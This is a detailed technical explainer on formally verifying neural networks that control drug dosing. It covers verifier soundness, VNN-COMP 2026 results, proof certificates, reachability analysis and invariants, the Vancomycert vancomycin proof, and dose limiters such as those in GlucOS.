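A method is *sound* if it never reports "proved" for a false property. It is *complete* if it always finds a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and memory. Interval bounds and DeepPoly are sound but incomplete, while *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists Reluplex and Marabou among the complete methods. Branch and bound makes linear relaxation complete for ReLU networks because each neuron has only two states, so the splitting must end.

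Soundness matters far more than completeness for a safety claim, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous device, whereas an incomplete one may waste a developer's time. The label "proved" does not show whether a tool is sound, so anyone judging such a result has to check which method produced it. For example, SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples the network's outputs, uses optimisation to look for extreme values, and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

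### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Each neuron that can be either on or off within the domain doubles the number of combinations. Well-chosen bounds rule out most of them in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

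One of those problems is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A small ReLU network can encode the puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the network can count the false clauses by adding these outputs. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, so two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The network adds these results into a second total, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals 0. A verifier that could always find such an input quickly, or quickly prove that none exists, could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

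This result concerns the hardest networks, and trained networks need not resemble them. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed 100 networks of the hardest kind to the 2026 competition. They encode puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 tools solved all of them.

### How far current verifiers reach

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the time limits averaged a little over two minutes per problem.

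The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94%. "Solved" covers both outcomes: 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. This selection of benchmarks shows how the winner's share varied:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Property | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | Limits on the advice given | 186 | 100% |
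| Drone controller | 6 | 275 | The drone remains stable | 80 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | Robustness, direction of change, if-then rules | 62 | 100% |
| Power-grid settings | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | Physical limits broken by at most a set amount | 69 | 99% |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 150,000 | 138 million | Robustness to changed pixels | 18 | 100% |
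| Small image transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness to changed pixels | 200 | 61.5% |

The 94% does not predict a medical developer's chance of success. The benchmarks' designers choose the problems, and some deliberately remove the easy ones. None of the benchmarks involves a device that doses a drug. The benchmark closest to medicine covers filters for chatbot questions, including medical ones, and the winner found counterexamples to 662 of its 1,080 properties.

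ACAS Xu is probably the best guide to whether small controllers can be verified. Its networks have 300 neurons in six layers, and three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The Virginia insulin network is similar in size, with eight inputs and 384 neurons, but it has 24 layers, and bounds tend to loosen with each layer. The ACAS Xu results are therefore encouraging, but they don't establish that the insulin network can be verified.

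The 2026 competition also introduced a new version of the property language that can describe several runs of a network at once. Developers need this for properties such as "more insulin never raises the predicted glucose", which compare two runs.

### Sixteen days for one property

By contrast, Bagheri and colleagues ran a check that took 16 days on their larger glucose predictor, which had 36 inputs but fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu network. The property was the limit of 20 mg/dL on the change per step. They first tried the verifier nnenum, which stopped with an error, and then used Marabou on a desktop computer with an ordinary processor. The check finished quickly when the twelve past glucose readings could range from 130 to 180 mg/dL, but it took the full 16 days when they could range from 109 to 180, about 12,000 times the time limit for an ACAS Xu problem.

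Part of the gap probably comes from the tools, since the leading entrants in 2026 used GPUs and newer methods. A current verifier might prove this property much faster. The tools cannot explain the difference between the two runs, however, because only the glucose range changed. Widening it by 21 mg/dL for twelve inputs at once made the domain (71/50)^12, or about 67, times as large.

A wider domain also tends to leave more neurons to split. A neuron is *stable* if it stays on, or stays off, for every input in the domain, and a stable neuron never needs to be split. In the flawed example, all five neurons are stable if x stays between 0.75 and 1, but none is stable if x ranges from 0 to 1.

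The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to how many of them are stable. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen demonstrated this with a competition benchmark built by Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has fewer stable neurons. This makes the same property harder to prove.

The number of inputs matters too. One benchmark contains artificial networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 of its problems. Splitting two input ranges into small pieces is easy, but halving each of 36 ranges once would produce about 69 billion pieces.

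The last big factor is how close the network's output comes to the limit. Interval bounds proved without a split that the two-neuron network never exceeds 2, but needed a split to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. If the clinical ceiling is 1.5 units and the network's largest dose is 1.49, the verifier's bounds have to be accurate to within 0.01. Training the network to keep doses below 1.2 would allow much looser bounds.

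These factors can outweigh size. PyRAT solved 15 of the 18 problems on the photo classifier, which has 138 million parameters, but only 8 of the 80 on the drone controller, which has 275 parameters. Each photo problem concerns small changes to one image, while the drone property covers a whole region of the controller's states.

How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Checks timed out 6.6% of the time on a network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255, and 1.3% of the time on one with the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255. The second network was much less accurate, however, at 57% compared with 84%. A medical developer could face the same trade-off between ease of verification and accurate dosing.

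Before starting a long verification run, developers can drop inputs that the network does not need, train it to stay well below the limit, and divide the domain into slices for separate computers. The slices must cover the domain without gaps, and any slice that times out remains unproved.

### Whether to trust the verifier

A developer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but trusting a "proved" verdict means trusting a large and heavily optimised program. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 such answers, and its developer reported a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58 and the winner gave one.

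The count probably misses some errors, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the image transformers in the table, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's full marks therefore do not establish that its proofs are correct, though they may be.

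For this reason, some benchmarks have answers that the organisers know or have hidden in advance. SoundnessBench's designers build networks with counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers on the benchmark's 60 problems, and the winner made its only mistake there. Vibecheck, which came second overall, made no mistakes anywhere in the main track. Its developers produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, so a tool written largely by AI currently has a better error record than several that researchers have developed for years.

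Verifiers also round numbers in their own calculations, separately from any rounding on the device, so their answers are least reliable when the network comes very close to the limit. The 2026 organisers stopped accepting a counterexample as proof of a violation if it broke the limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A developer can avoid most such disputes by proving a slightly stricter property, such as a ceiling of 1.49 instead of 1.5.

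Sometimes the tool's limitations force a change to the property. To prove that a concentration is at most C_safe, a verifier must search for one strictly above it, but Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. Searching for concentrations at or above C_safe instead would mean proving a stricter property, which may be false right at the limit. *Vancomycert* therefore splits the domain. For concentrations up to 99% of the limit, it proves that the dose keeps the patient's concentration strictly below the limit. For the last 1%, it proves that the proposed dose is smaller than a tiny amount that it treats as zero.

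### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Proving that a mature verifier has no bugs would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output a *proof certificate*, a record of its proof that a much smaller program can check.

The two-neuron network gives a simple example of a certificate. Let a and b be the outputs of its two neurons. Linear relaxation showed that a ≤ x and b ≤ 1 − x, and a violation would require a + b > 1.5. The certificate is the instruction to multiply each of the first two inequalities by 1 and add them. The sum, a + b ≤ 1, contradicts the violation. In a real proof the multipliers are harder to find, but the checker still only has to multiply, add and compare.

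*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that rounding cannot affect the check and nobody has to trust the solver that found them. *Incremental Certificate Learning* shows that the time to check one certificate grows in proportion to the size of the constraints and the fractions. However, a proof that splits the domain needs a certificate for every branch, so a 16-day search could produce a very large file.

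The program that checks the proofs must also be trustworthy. Marabou can produce proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues therefore built a separate checker in Imandra, an industrial reasoning system, and proved the checker correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

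Recent work connects verifiers to *proof assistants*, programs that check mathematical proofs one step at a time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends the Vehicle language so that it can pass a network's verified property to four proof assistants: Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and Imandra. The proof assistant then checks everything built on the property but assumes the property itself. *Vancomycert* uses the same arrangement with Rocq, and lists a bug in the solver or in the translation among the things that could invalidate its proof.

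*TorchLean* (2026) tries to close this gap for the proof assistant Lean. It defines the network once, inside Lean, and uses that definition both to run the network and to verify it. It accepts results from outside tools only after Lean has checked their certificates against that definition. The proof does not cover the fast numerical routines that run the network.

Certificates are not yet routine. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them from every competitor as a longer-term goal. Until then, a developer can run two verifiers that use different methods, such as the constraint solver Marabou and the bound-propagation tool α,β-CROWN, and record the version and settings of each. Agreement between them is fairly good evidence that the result is correct, although a mistake in the property file would lead both to the same wrong conclusion.

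### Certificates that hold with high probability

If a network is too large for any verifier, developers can sometimes obtain a statistical guarantee instead. The best-known method, *randomized smoothing*, applies to networks that sort inputs into classes. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them, and returns the most common answer.

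The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every input. Suppose that, with such noise, the network gives the answer A with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. A theorem then guarantees that the smoothed classifier also answers A for every input within this distance of x:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so p = 0.975 gives a radius of about 1.96σ. The theorem holds for any network structure, so the method works for networks of any size.

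Nobody knows p exactly, so developers estimate it by sampling. If the network answers A for all of 1,000 noisy copies, then by the rule of 3, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 2.75σ. If it answers A for all of 100,000 copies, the radius grows only to about 4σ. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the network more likely to answer wrongly.

This guarantee is weaker than a proof. It holds with 95% confidence for each input, so among 1,000 certified scans up to about 50 certificates could be wrong. Developers can demand higher confidence if they accept a smaller radius or use more samples. Like the robustness proofs for scans, the guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of one input. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, so the device would have to run the network hundreds or thousands of times for each answer.

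If a dose calculator averaged the flawed network's dose over noise with σ = 0.1, the result at x = 0.701 would be about 0.41, because the noise almost always moves x out of the spike. A guarantee about the averaged dose would be correct, but the device would still deliver 2.402 if it then ran the original network once without the noise.

Other methods estimate a range that contains most outputs. Two of the 2026 competitors, NNV and n2v, offer an option based on *conformal prediction*, which runs the network on a random sample of inputs and uses the results to set bounds that will contain the output for a new input with a chosen probability. This option can handle larger networks and more inputs than their exact methods can. But the probability applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and it allows rare failures. Even the flawed network gives a dose of at most 1.5 for at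 least 99.9% of uniformly drawn inputs, because the spike's overdoses occupy only 0.09% of the domain.

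## Proving that the network and the patient together stay safe

As with insulin, limiting each dose does not prevent an overdose, because doses can add up. Suppose a patient with weak kidneys swallows 500 mg of an antibiotic every 12 hours, and the concentration in the blood should stay below 20 mg/L. The drug spreads through a volume of 50 L, and the body takes about 35 hours to eliminate half of it. A standard equation for oral drugs gives a peak concentration of 9.2 mg/L after the first dose, 16.7 after the second and 22.6 after the third.

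A safety proof has to cover the whole loop, in which the concentration determines the dose and the dose changes the concentration. *Reachability analysis* covers a fixed number of doses by computing a set that contains every state the patient could reach. An *invariant* is a condition that, once true, stays true after every step, so it can cover any number of doses.

### Pushing a set of patients through time

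Reachability analysis starts from a set of patient states, such as every concentration between 14 and 16 mg/L, and repeats the same steps for each dose:

1. Bound the network's dose over every state in the set, with the methods that verify a network by itself.
2. Put the states and doses through the patient model to bound the concentration until the next dose.
3. Compare these bounds with the limit, then start again from the set of states at the next dose.

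An analysis that tracks only ranges can include concentrations that never occur. Suppose the network always chooses the dose that raises the concentration from c to exactly 20 mg/L, and the body then clears a quarter of the drug before the next dose. The true concentration is 20 mg/L after every dose and 15 mg/L before every dose except the first. For c between 14 and 16 mg/L, the analysis finds that the rise is between 4 and 6 mg/L, but it loses the connection between the rise and c. It therefore puts the concentration after the dose between 18 and 22 mg/L. The upper limit comes from adding the largest rise to the highest starting concentration, a combination the network would never produce.

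| Dose | Computed range before (mg/L) | Computed range after (mg/L) | True value after (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 to 16 | 18 to 22 | 20 |
| 2 | 13.5 to 16.5 | 17 to 23 | 20 |
| 3 | 12.75 to 17.25 | 15.5 to 24.5 | 20 |

The computed range widens by 50% with every dose, although the true range has shrunk to a single value. If the limit were 24 mg/L, the analysis would prove the first two doses safe but not the third. This wouldn't show that the third dose is unsafe, because the computed range includes concentrations that no patient reaches.

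CLIPPER, the tool in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), runs a ranges-only analysis first. Where a check fails, it switches to a more precise version that carries linear formulas from step to step. In the example, it would record the rise as 20 − c, so c would cancel and the answer would be exactly 20. Linear formulas only approximate a real network and curved patient equations, so some error remains and builds up.

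In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured this growth on a simulated rover that a small ReLU network steers around an obstacle. They computed the set of starting states from which the rover could hit the obstacle, once with a popular verification tool, NNV, and once with a more precise method that works on a fine grid of states. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's over half a second and 3.17 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The grid method avoids most of the growth, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of variables.

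Simulating many random runs takes less computation, but it can miss the dangerous ones. For another rover controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 random runs from each starting state and missed many of the unsafe states that the grid method found.

Acting more often also makes a controller harder to verify, because each action adds another step to the analysis, with its own error. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that a controller that acts more often usually performs better, but tools can prove a smaller region safe.

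Current tools handle fairly short horizons. Researchers compare them each year in a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmarks, which are vehicles, aircraft and mechanical systems. In one, the tools check whether a car with a neural cruise control could get too close to a braking car within 5 seconds. The 2026 round again had 12 benchmarks, with four tools (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

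Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on the 12 problems from 2025, with horizons of 10 to 50 decisions. CLIPPER proved six properties and computed the reachable sets for four problems whose property is false. No tool solved the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four.

Fifty decisions would cover just over four hours for an insulin pump that doses every five minutes, and 25 days for an antibiotic taken every 12 hours, which is longer than most courses. A fixed horizon is therefore a serious limitation for the pump and perhaps a tolerable one for the antibiotic. The analysis also covers only the patients whose constants went into it, and those constants vary with age, weight and kidney function.

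### A condition that renews itself

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe a way to remove the time limit. They divide the states into a finite number of cells and compute which cells the system can enter from each one in a single step. They follow these links outward from the starting cells until no new cell appears. The system can never leave the cells found this way, so if none of them is unsafe, the system is safe indefinitely.

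Being in one of the listed cells is an invariant. To prove an invariant, an engineer only has to show that it holds at the start and that one step cannot break it. In the earlier example, "the concentration before a dose is at most 20 mg/L" is an invariant. If it holds, the next dose brings the concentration to exactly 20 and the body then lowers it to 15, so it still holds. The same argument covers every later dose. Errors do not build up, because the analysis of each step starts from the same condition instead of from the result of the previous step.

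The hard part is finding a suitable invariant, because the safety requirement itself may not be one. For an insulin pump, "glucose is at least 70 mg/dL" is not an invariant. A patient at 75 with a lot of active insulin will fall below 70 even if the pump stops immediately. The invariant would also have to limit active insulin, allowing more at higher glucose, and even then a long run could lower the patient's glucose enough to violate it. An upper limit on an antibiotic's concentration is much easier to prove, since the body keeps removing the drug and skipping a dose never raises the concentration.

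### Keeping vancomycin under its limit

*Vancomycert* takes advantage of this. Vancomycin treats severe infections, but too much of it damages the kidneys, which happened to 31.7% of patients on the drug in one study the paper cites. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Every 12 hours it proposes a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The training data consisted of about 2,400 dosing decisions, generated by applying a simple rule to 50 simulated patients for 24 days.

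The proof has two halves, which meet in a single property. In the proof assistant Rocq, the researchers proved that any dosing function with this property keeps the concentration under the limit for any number of doses. The verifier Marabou then proved that the network has the property, which has the form already given for this drug:

c + K × f(c) ≤ C_safe

Here c is the concentration when the network chooses the dose f(c), C_safe is the limit, and K is the most that one milligram of the drug can add to the concentration. To find K, the researchers use a standard equation for the concentration at time t after a single oral dose D:

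C(D, t) = D × ka / (Vd × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke × t) − e^(−ka × t))

The constant ka sets how fast the gut absorbs the drug, ke sets how fast the body eliminates it, and Vd is the volume it spreads through. The concentration rises while absorption is faster than elimination, then falls. At the peak the slope is zero, which means that ka × e^(−ka × t) equals ke × e^(−ke × t). Solving for t gives:

t_peak = ln(ka / ke) / (ka − ke)

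When this time goes back into the first equation, most of the terms cancel, and dividing by D leaves:

K = (1 / Vd) × (ka / ke)^(−ke / (ka − ke))

If ka = 1 and ke = 0.1 per hour, and Vd = 50 L, the peak comes about 2.6 hours after the dose, and K is about 0.0155 mg/L per milligram. If the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient is at 12 mg/L, the concentration can rise by at most 8 mg/L, so the largest permitted dose is about 517 mg.

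The proof for any number of doses is by induction. Suppose the concentration has stayed under the limit until the next dose is due. At that moment the earlier doses together contribute c, and their contribution can only fall because all of them are past their peaks. The new dose adds at most K × f(c), so the total stays at or below c + K × f(c) until the following dose. By the property, this sum is at most C_safe. The same argument then applies to the following dose.

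The argument fails if the device doses before the previous dose has peaked, because the drug still in the gut is not counted in c. With the constants above, suppose a device doses every hour and always gives the largest amount the property allows. The first dose, to a patient with no drug in the blood, is about 1,290 mg. An hour later the concentration is 15.4 mg/L, so the property allows another 296 mg. The first dose is still being absorbed, and the concentration reaches about 24 mg/L. The theorem therefore requires the interval between doses to be at least t_peak.

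The exponentials in K are usually irrational, and a verifier needs rational numbers, so engineers have to round K up. Which way to round each exponential depends on whether ka is larger than ke. *Vancomycert* swaps these two cases in its prose but states them correctly in its full specification. An engineer who followed the prose would round K down and prove a property that is slightly too weak.

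Daggitt and colleagues include the case study in their work on the Vehicle language and print the file that Vehicle generates for Rocq. The file's rounded K is about 0.1% above the exact value, and a Rocq library for interval arithmetic proves that each exponential was rounded correctly. The Rocq proof runs to about 1,200 lines. To their knowledge, it is the first in a general-purpose proof assistant to establish safety over unlimited time for a neural controller acting on a continuously changing system. Earlier work on aircraft controllers had joined the two halves of such a proof by hand. Vehicle generates both the verifier's queries and the Rocq file from one specification, so both halves use the same version of the property.

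### What the theorem takes as given

Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking it. It represents the network as an unknown function with the stated property and never processes the network's weights. If Marabou's result were wrong, the theorem would still hold for functions with that property, but it would no longer apply to the device. Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect Vehicle to certified checkers like the one that Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built for Marabou.

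The axiom also depends on a small piece of device software. Close to the limit, the proof counts any dose below 0.001 as zero, so the software must ensure that the device delivers nothing when the network proposes less than that.

A more important gap is that the theorem does not count drug already in the blood when the device starts. The network uses the starting concentration to choose the first dose, but the theorem then adds up only the doses the network chose and bases each later dose on that sum. The theorem as stated therefore does not bound the patient's actual drug concentration.

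Whether this matters depends on how the device obtains c. Suppose the patient starts at 12 mg/L and receives 517 mg. Twelve hours later, 3.5 mg/L remains from that dose and 3.6 mg/L from the starting drug, so the true concentration is 7.1 mg/L. A device that measures this concentration can give at most 835 mg. A device that calculates it from its own dose records would miss the starting drug, get 3.5 mg/L, and could give up to 1,068 mg. That dose would raise the concentration to about 22 mg/L, above the limit, even though the network has the proven property.

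An easy repair seems to be adding a term c × e^(−ke × t) to the sum for the drug already in the patient's body at the start. That term only falls, so the induction works as before. The proof also requires any dose that the patient took before the device started to be past its peak.

In this model, the sum of single-dose curves is exact because the rate of elimination is proportional to the concentration. *Vancomycert* describes the sum as an overestimate, on the grounds that the body eliminates drug faster when the total concentration is higher, but the sum provides no safety margin. The property does include a margin, because it ignores the fall in the old drug while the gut absorbs the new dose. In the 517 mg example, the concentration peaks at about 17.7 mg/L, not 20 mg/L.

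The property holds for every temperature and white cell count in the input domain, so the researchers argue that changes in these values during treatment do not affect safety. But a patient who recovers may well leave the domain, since a normal white cell count can be below its minimum. The simulator would never reveal this problem because it keeps both values within fixed limits. A device could replace readings outside the domain with the nearest values inside it before the network receives them. The proof would then apply, since the property concerns only the concentration and the dose.

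### From the equations to a patient

Even a complete proof would apply only to the equations, and the first difference from a real patient is how the drug enters the body. The equation describes a drug that the gut absorbs, but the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors use capsules for infections inside the gut and give the drug into a vein for infections elsewhere. For example, patients in a randomised trial of model-based dosing at Ghent University Hospital received vancomycin by continuous infusion (Deschepper, 2026, *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion*).

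An injection reaches the blood immediately, so K becomes 1/Vd, the most a milligram could raise the concentration. Giving the 517 mg as a single injection would raise the patient's concentration from 12 to 22.3 mg/L. Spreading the dose over an hour would still raise it to 20.7 mg/L.

The second difference is that the model has a single compartment. In a real patient, vancomycin first enters the blood and nearby tissue and then spreads more slowly. If the drug initially reaches only half of the 50 L, an injection first raises the concentration twice as much as the model predicts.

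The method also works for models with several compartments and for continuous infusions. In the usual models with several compartments, the blood concentration from one injection still keeps falling once the injection ends. The induction therefore works with K equal to 1 divided by the volume the drug first enters, although the permitted doses are considerably smaller. With a continuous infusion, the amount the pump delivers between two measurements can replace the dose.

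The proof also takes the patient's constants as known. Suppose the volume is really 35 L instead of 50. Then K is 0.0221, and the 517 mg dose could take the concentration to 23.4 mg/L by the bound that the proof uses. In general, if the true factor is K′, the possible excess over the limit is:

(K′ / K − 1) × (C_safe − c)

This error does not build up if the device measures the concentration for each dose. Slow elimination, the danger in the opening example, then matters less than a wrong volume, because the next measurement includes any drug left over.

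The researchers' simulator adjusts the volume for each patient's age and weight, but the proof uses one value for everyone from 50 to 100 kg. If the volume varied with weight, the proof would require multiplying the network's output by a function of one of its inputs, which Marabou cannot handle. Developers could split the patients' weight range into bands and verify each band with its own K.

Developers could also use a single worst case. The network never proposes a negative dose, so if the property holds for one value of K, it holds for every smaller value. K never exceeds 1/Vd, so developers can use the smallest plausible volume and ignore ka and ke in this step, although the interval must still be at least t_peak. This lowers the dose for most patients. With 35 L as the smallest volume, the patient at 12 mg/L could receive at most 280 mg instead of 517 mg.

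The constants in the generated file cannot describe a vancomycin patient. The file sets ka to 4.5, ke to 3.5, Vd to 10, the limit to 30 and the interval to 2, without units. If the time unit is an hour, the body eliminates half the drug in 12 minutes, whereas a person with healthy kidneys takes several hours. Less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due, so doses barely accumulate in the modeled patient. The Rocq half of the proof still covers other constants, but the Marabou half must be rerun whenever K is larger or the limit changes.

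These constants can also be entered incorrectly. The command that Daggitt and colleagues print sets ka to 3.5 and ke to 4.5, the reverse of the values in the generated file. For a patient with the file's constants, a check with the reversed values would make K 22% too small. A network could pass that check and still raise the concentration to 38.6, above the limit of 30.

Another assumption is that the network receives the exact concentration. If a blood test reads 1.2 mg/L too low, the network may give enough drug to exceed the limit by that amount. Developers can allow for this by subtracting the largest expected error from the limit used in the proof. The Vehicle team include measurement error in a different example, in which a car stays on the road in a crosswind although its position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 units.

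Only data can show whether the equations describe real patients well enough, but a theorem can narrow what the data need to show. For this property, they need to show how much a milligram can add to the concentration and when the peak occurs, not the whole course of the concentration over weeks.

The proof does not show that the treatment works. The researchers did not evaluate the network's clinical performance, because they built it only to show that a network could be trained to have the property. A network that proposed almost no vancomycin would also pass, just as a glucose predictor that ignores insulin passes its check. Here too, the solution is to add a second property, which would set a minimum dose for a patient who has a low concentration and signs of infection. That minimum would have to stay below the safe maximum for every patient in the domain.

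### Other drugs

The method's advantage is that it gives each tool the part of the proof it suits. Marabou can handle a large network, but only linear properties of a single decision. Rocq can reason about exponentials and unlimited time, but would struggle with thousands of weights. *Vancomycert* presents the result as applying to any oral drug, since another drug changes only the constants. The researchers also believe the approach extends to any system of equations whose response to a dose is smooth almost everywhere and has a single peak.

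The claim about oral drugs is too broad. The induction works only if the contributions of separate doses add, and they do not add when elimination is near its maximum rate, as happens with the epilepsy drug phenytoin at ordinary doses. A new dose then slows the removal of the old one, so the sum of single-dose curves can underestimate the drug's concentration. The worst-case value K = 1/Vd would still be safe in a one-compartment model if the gut had finished absorbing earlier doses, because the blood cannot contain more drug than was there before plus the new dose.

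The researchers name *vasopressors*, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, as a possible next application. The invariant would need a lower limit on blood pressure as well as an upper one, because stopping these drugs can be as dangerous as giving too much. To keep the patient above the lower limit, the network would have to give enough drug at every step, and the patient model would need a reliable lower bound on how strongly the patient responds.

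## Limiting the doses of a network that cannot be proved safe

A verifier may run out of time on a network, or find counterexamples that retraining does not remove. Even a successful proof no longer applies once developers change the network's weights. In these cases, developers can leave the network unproved and restrict what it can do to the patient. They can add a *dose limiter*, simple software that checks each dose the network proposes and reduces any that exceeds a safe bound. Or they can train the network to copy a controller that researchers have already tested in people, and rely on the results of those tests.

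### Capping a single dose

For vancomycin, the limiter takes one line. The theorem in *Vancomycert* covers any dosing function that keeps c + K × dose at or below C_safe. The device can impose that condition on whatever dose f(c) the network proposes, by delivering:

dose = min(f(c), (C_safe − c) / K)

With the values used earlier (a limit of 20 mg/L, a patient at 12 mg/L and K of about 0.0155), the cap is about 517 mg, so the patient receives 517 mg even if a faulty network asks for 5,000 mg. The condition follows algebraically from the formula for a network of any size, so there is no need to run Marabou, and the theorem about repeated doses still applies. The cap also covers a recovering patient whose white cell count has left the network's input domain, because it depends only on the concentration and K. The theorem still depends on its other assumptions, including the value of K and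 an accurate concentration.

A single fixed dose ceiling does not work for insulin because the right dose depends heavily on meals. A ceiling low enough to be safe overnight would be much too low after dinner.

### Letting the network run three hours ahead

Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) designed GlucOS, an iPhone app that runs an insulin pump, so that a person could use any dosing model, even a malicious one, without a serious overdose. They start from the premise that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total insulin over a long enough period, because food and the body's own glucose production determine how much a person needs. The algorithms differ in timing. Injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb, so a network that predicts a meal can do better by dosing early.

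The app therefore pairs the network with a simple controller that reacts only to what the sensor and pump have already recorded. It works out how much insulin the current glucose calls for and subtracts the insulin that has not yet taken effect. Every five minutes, the app goes through these steps:

1. The simple controller and the network each propose a pump rate for the next 30 minutes.
2. The limiter adds up how much more insulin the pump has delivered over the past three hours than the simple controller would have.
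3. If the network is still within its allowance, the pump follows the network. Otherwise the limiter cuts the network's rate to fit.

The allowance is three hours of background insulin, the steady supply that a person needs even without eating. Suppose someone's background rate is 1 unit per hour, so the allowance is 3 units. If the simple controller proposes 1 unit per hour and the network proposes 4, the network exceeds the controller by 3 units per hour and uses up the allowance in one hour.

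| Time | Network proposes (units/hour) | Simple controller proposes (units/hour) | Pump delivers (units/hour) | Extra insulin in the past three hours, at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 units |
| Second and third hours | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 units |
| Fourth hour | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 units |

During the fourth hour, the extra insulin from the first hour drops out of the three-hour window, so the network can again give more than the simple controller would. A network whose output is always too high can therefore average 1 unit per hour more than the simple controller indefinitely.

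Venugopalan and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because, if the network predicts a meal that never comes, the body's continuing glucose production uses up the extra insulin over the next three hours. But this works only if the pump delivers less background insulin in the meantime. The table keeps the simple controller at 1 unit per hour to simplify the arithmetic. The real controller counts the 3 extra units as active insulin and would probably propose little or nothing after the first hour. If it stayed at zero after that, even a network that always gave the largest dose allowed would average 1 unit per hour, the background rate.

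The bound limits an overdose but does not exclude harm, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. If a unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the 3 extra units could lower it by up to 120 mg/dL before the reduced background insulin offsets them. A separate rule provides some protection by setting the pump's rate to zero when current or predicted glucose is at or below a shut-off level.

### What the proofs cover

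The 2024 paper compares 25 lines of verified code in Swift, Apple's programming language, with the dose calculation in OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system. The OpenAPS function has 1,192 lines of JavaScript, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches. The paper describes the two as the same function, but in a 2025 revision, Venugopalan and colleagues say the 25 lines "moderate" insulin doses. The later description is fairer because the 25 lines only have to limit a bad dose. That makes them easier to verify than OpenAPS, which has to work out a good one.

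The proofs cover more than those 25 lines. The researchers translated eight functions by hand from Swift into Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about programs, and proved 31 conditions on them. Several are limits that a clinician could read:

- The pump's rate is never negative and never above the user's maximum.
- At least 4.2 minutes pass between small automatic doses.
- The app gives such a dose only if glucose is at least 20 mg/dL above target.
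- The network's departure from the simple controller stays within the calculated bounds.

The work uncovered nine bugs, none of them in the core algorithms. Seven let the app issue commands with invalid values, such as a negative dose or a delivery period of zero seconds. A user who entered the same start and end time for a background rate could have triggered a division by zero. Testers tend to concentrate on the dosing formula, so they could easily have missed errors in the settings screens.

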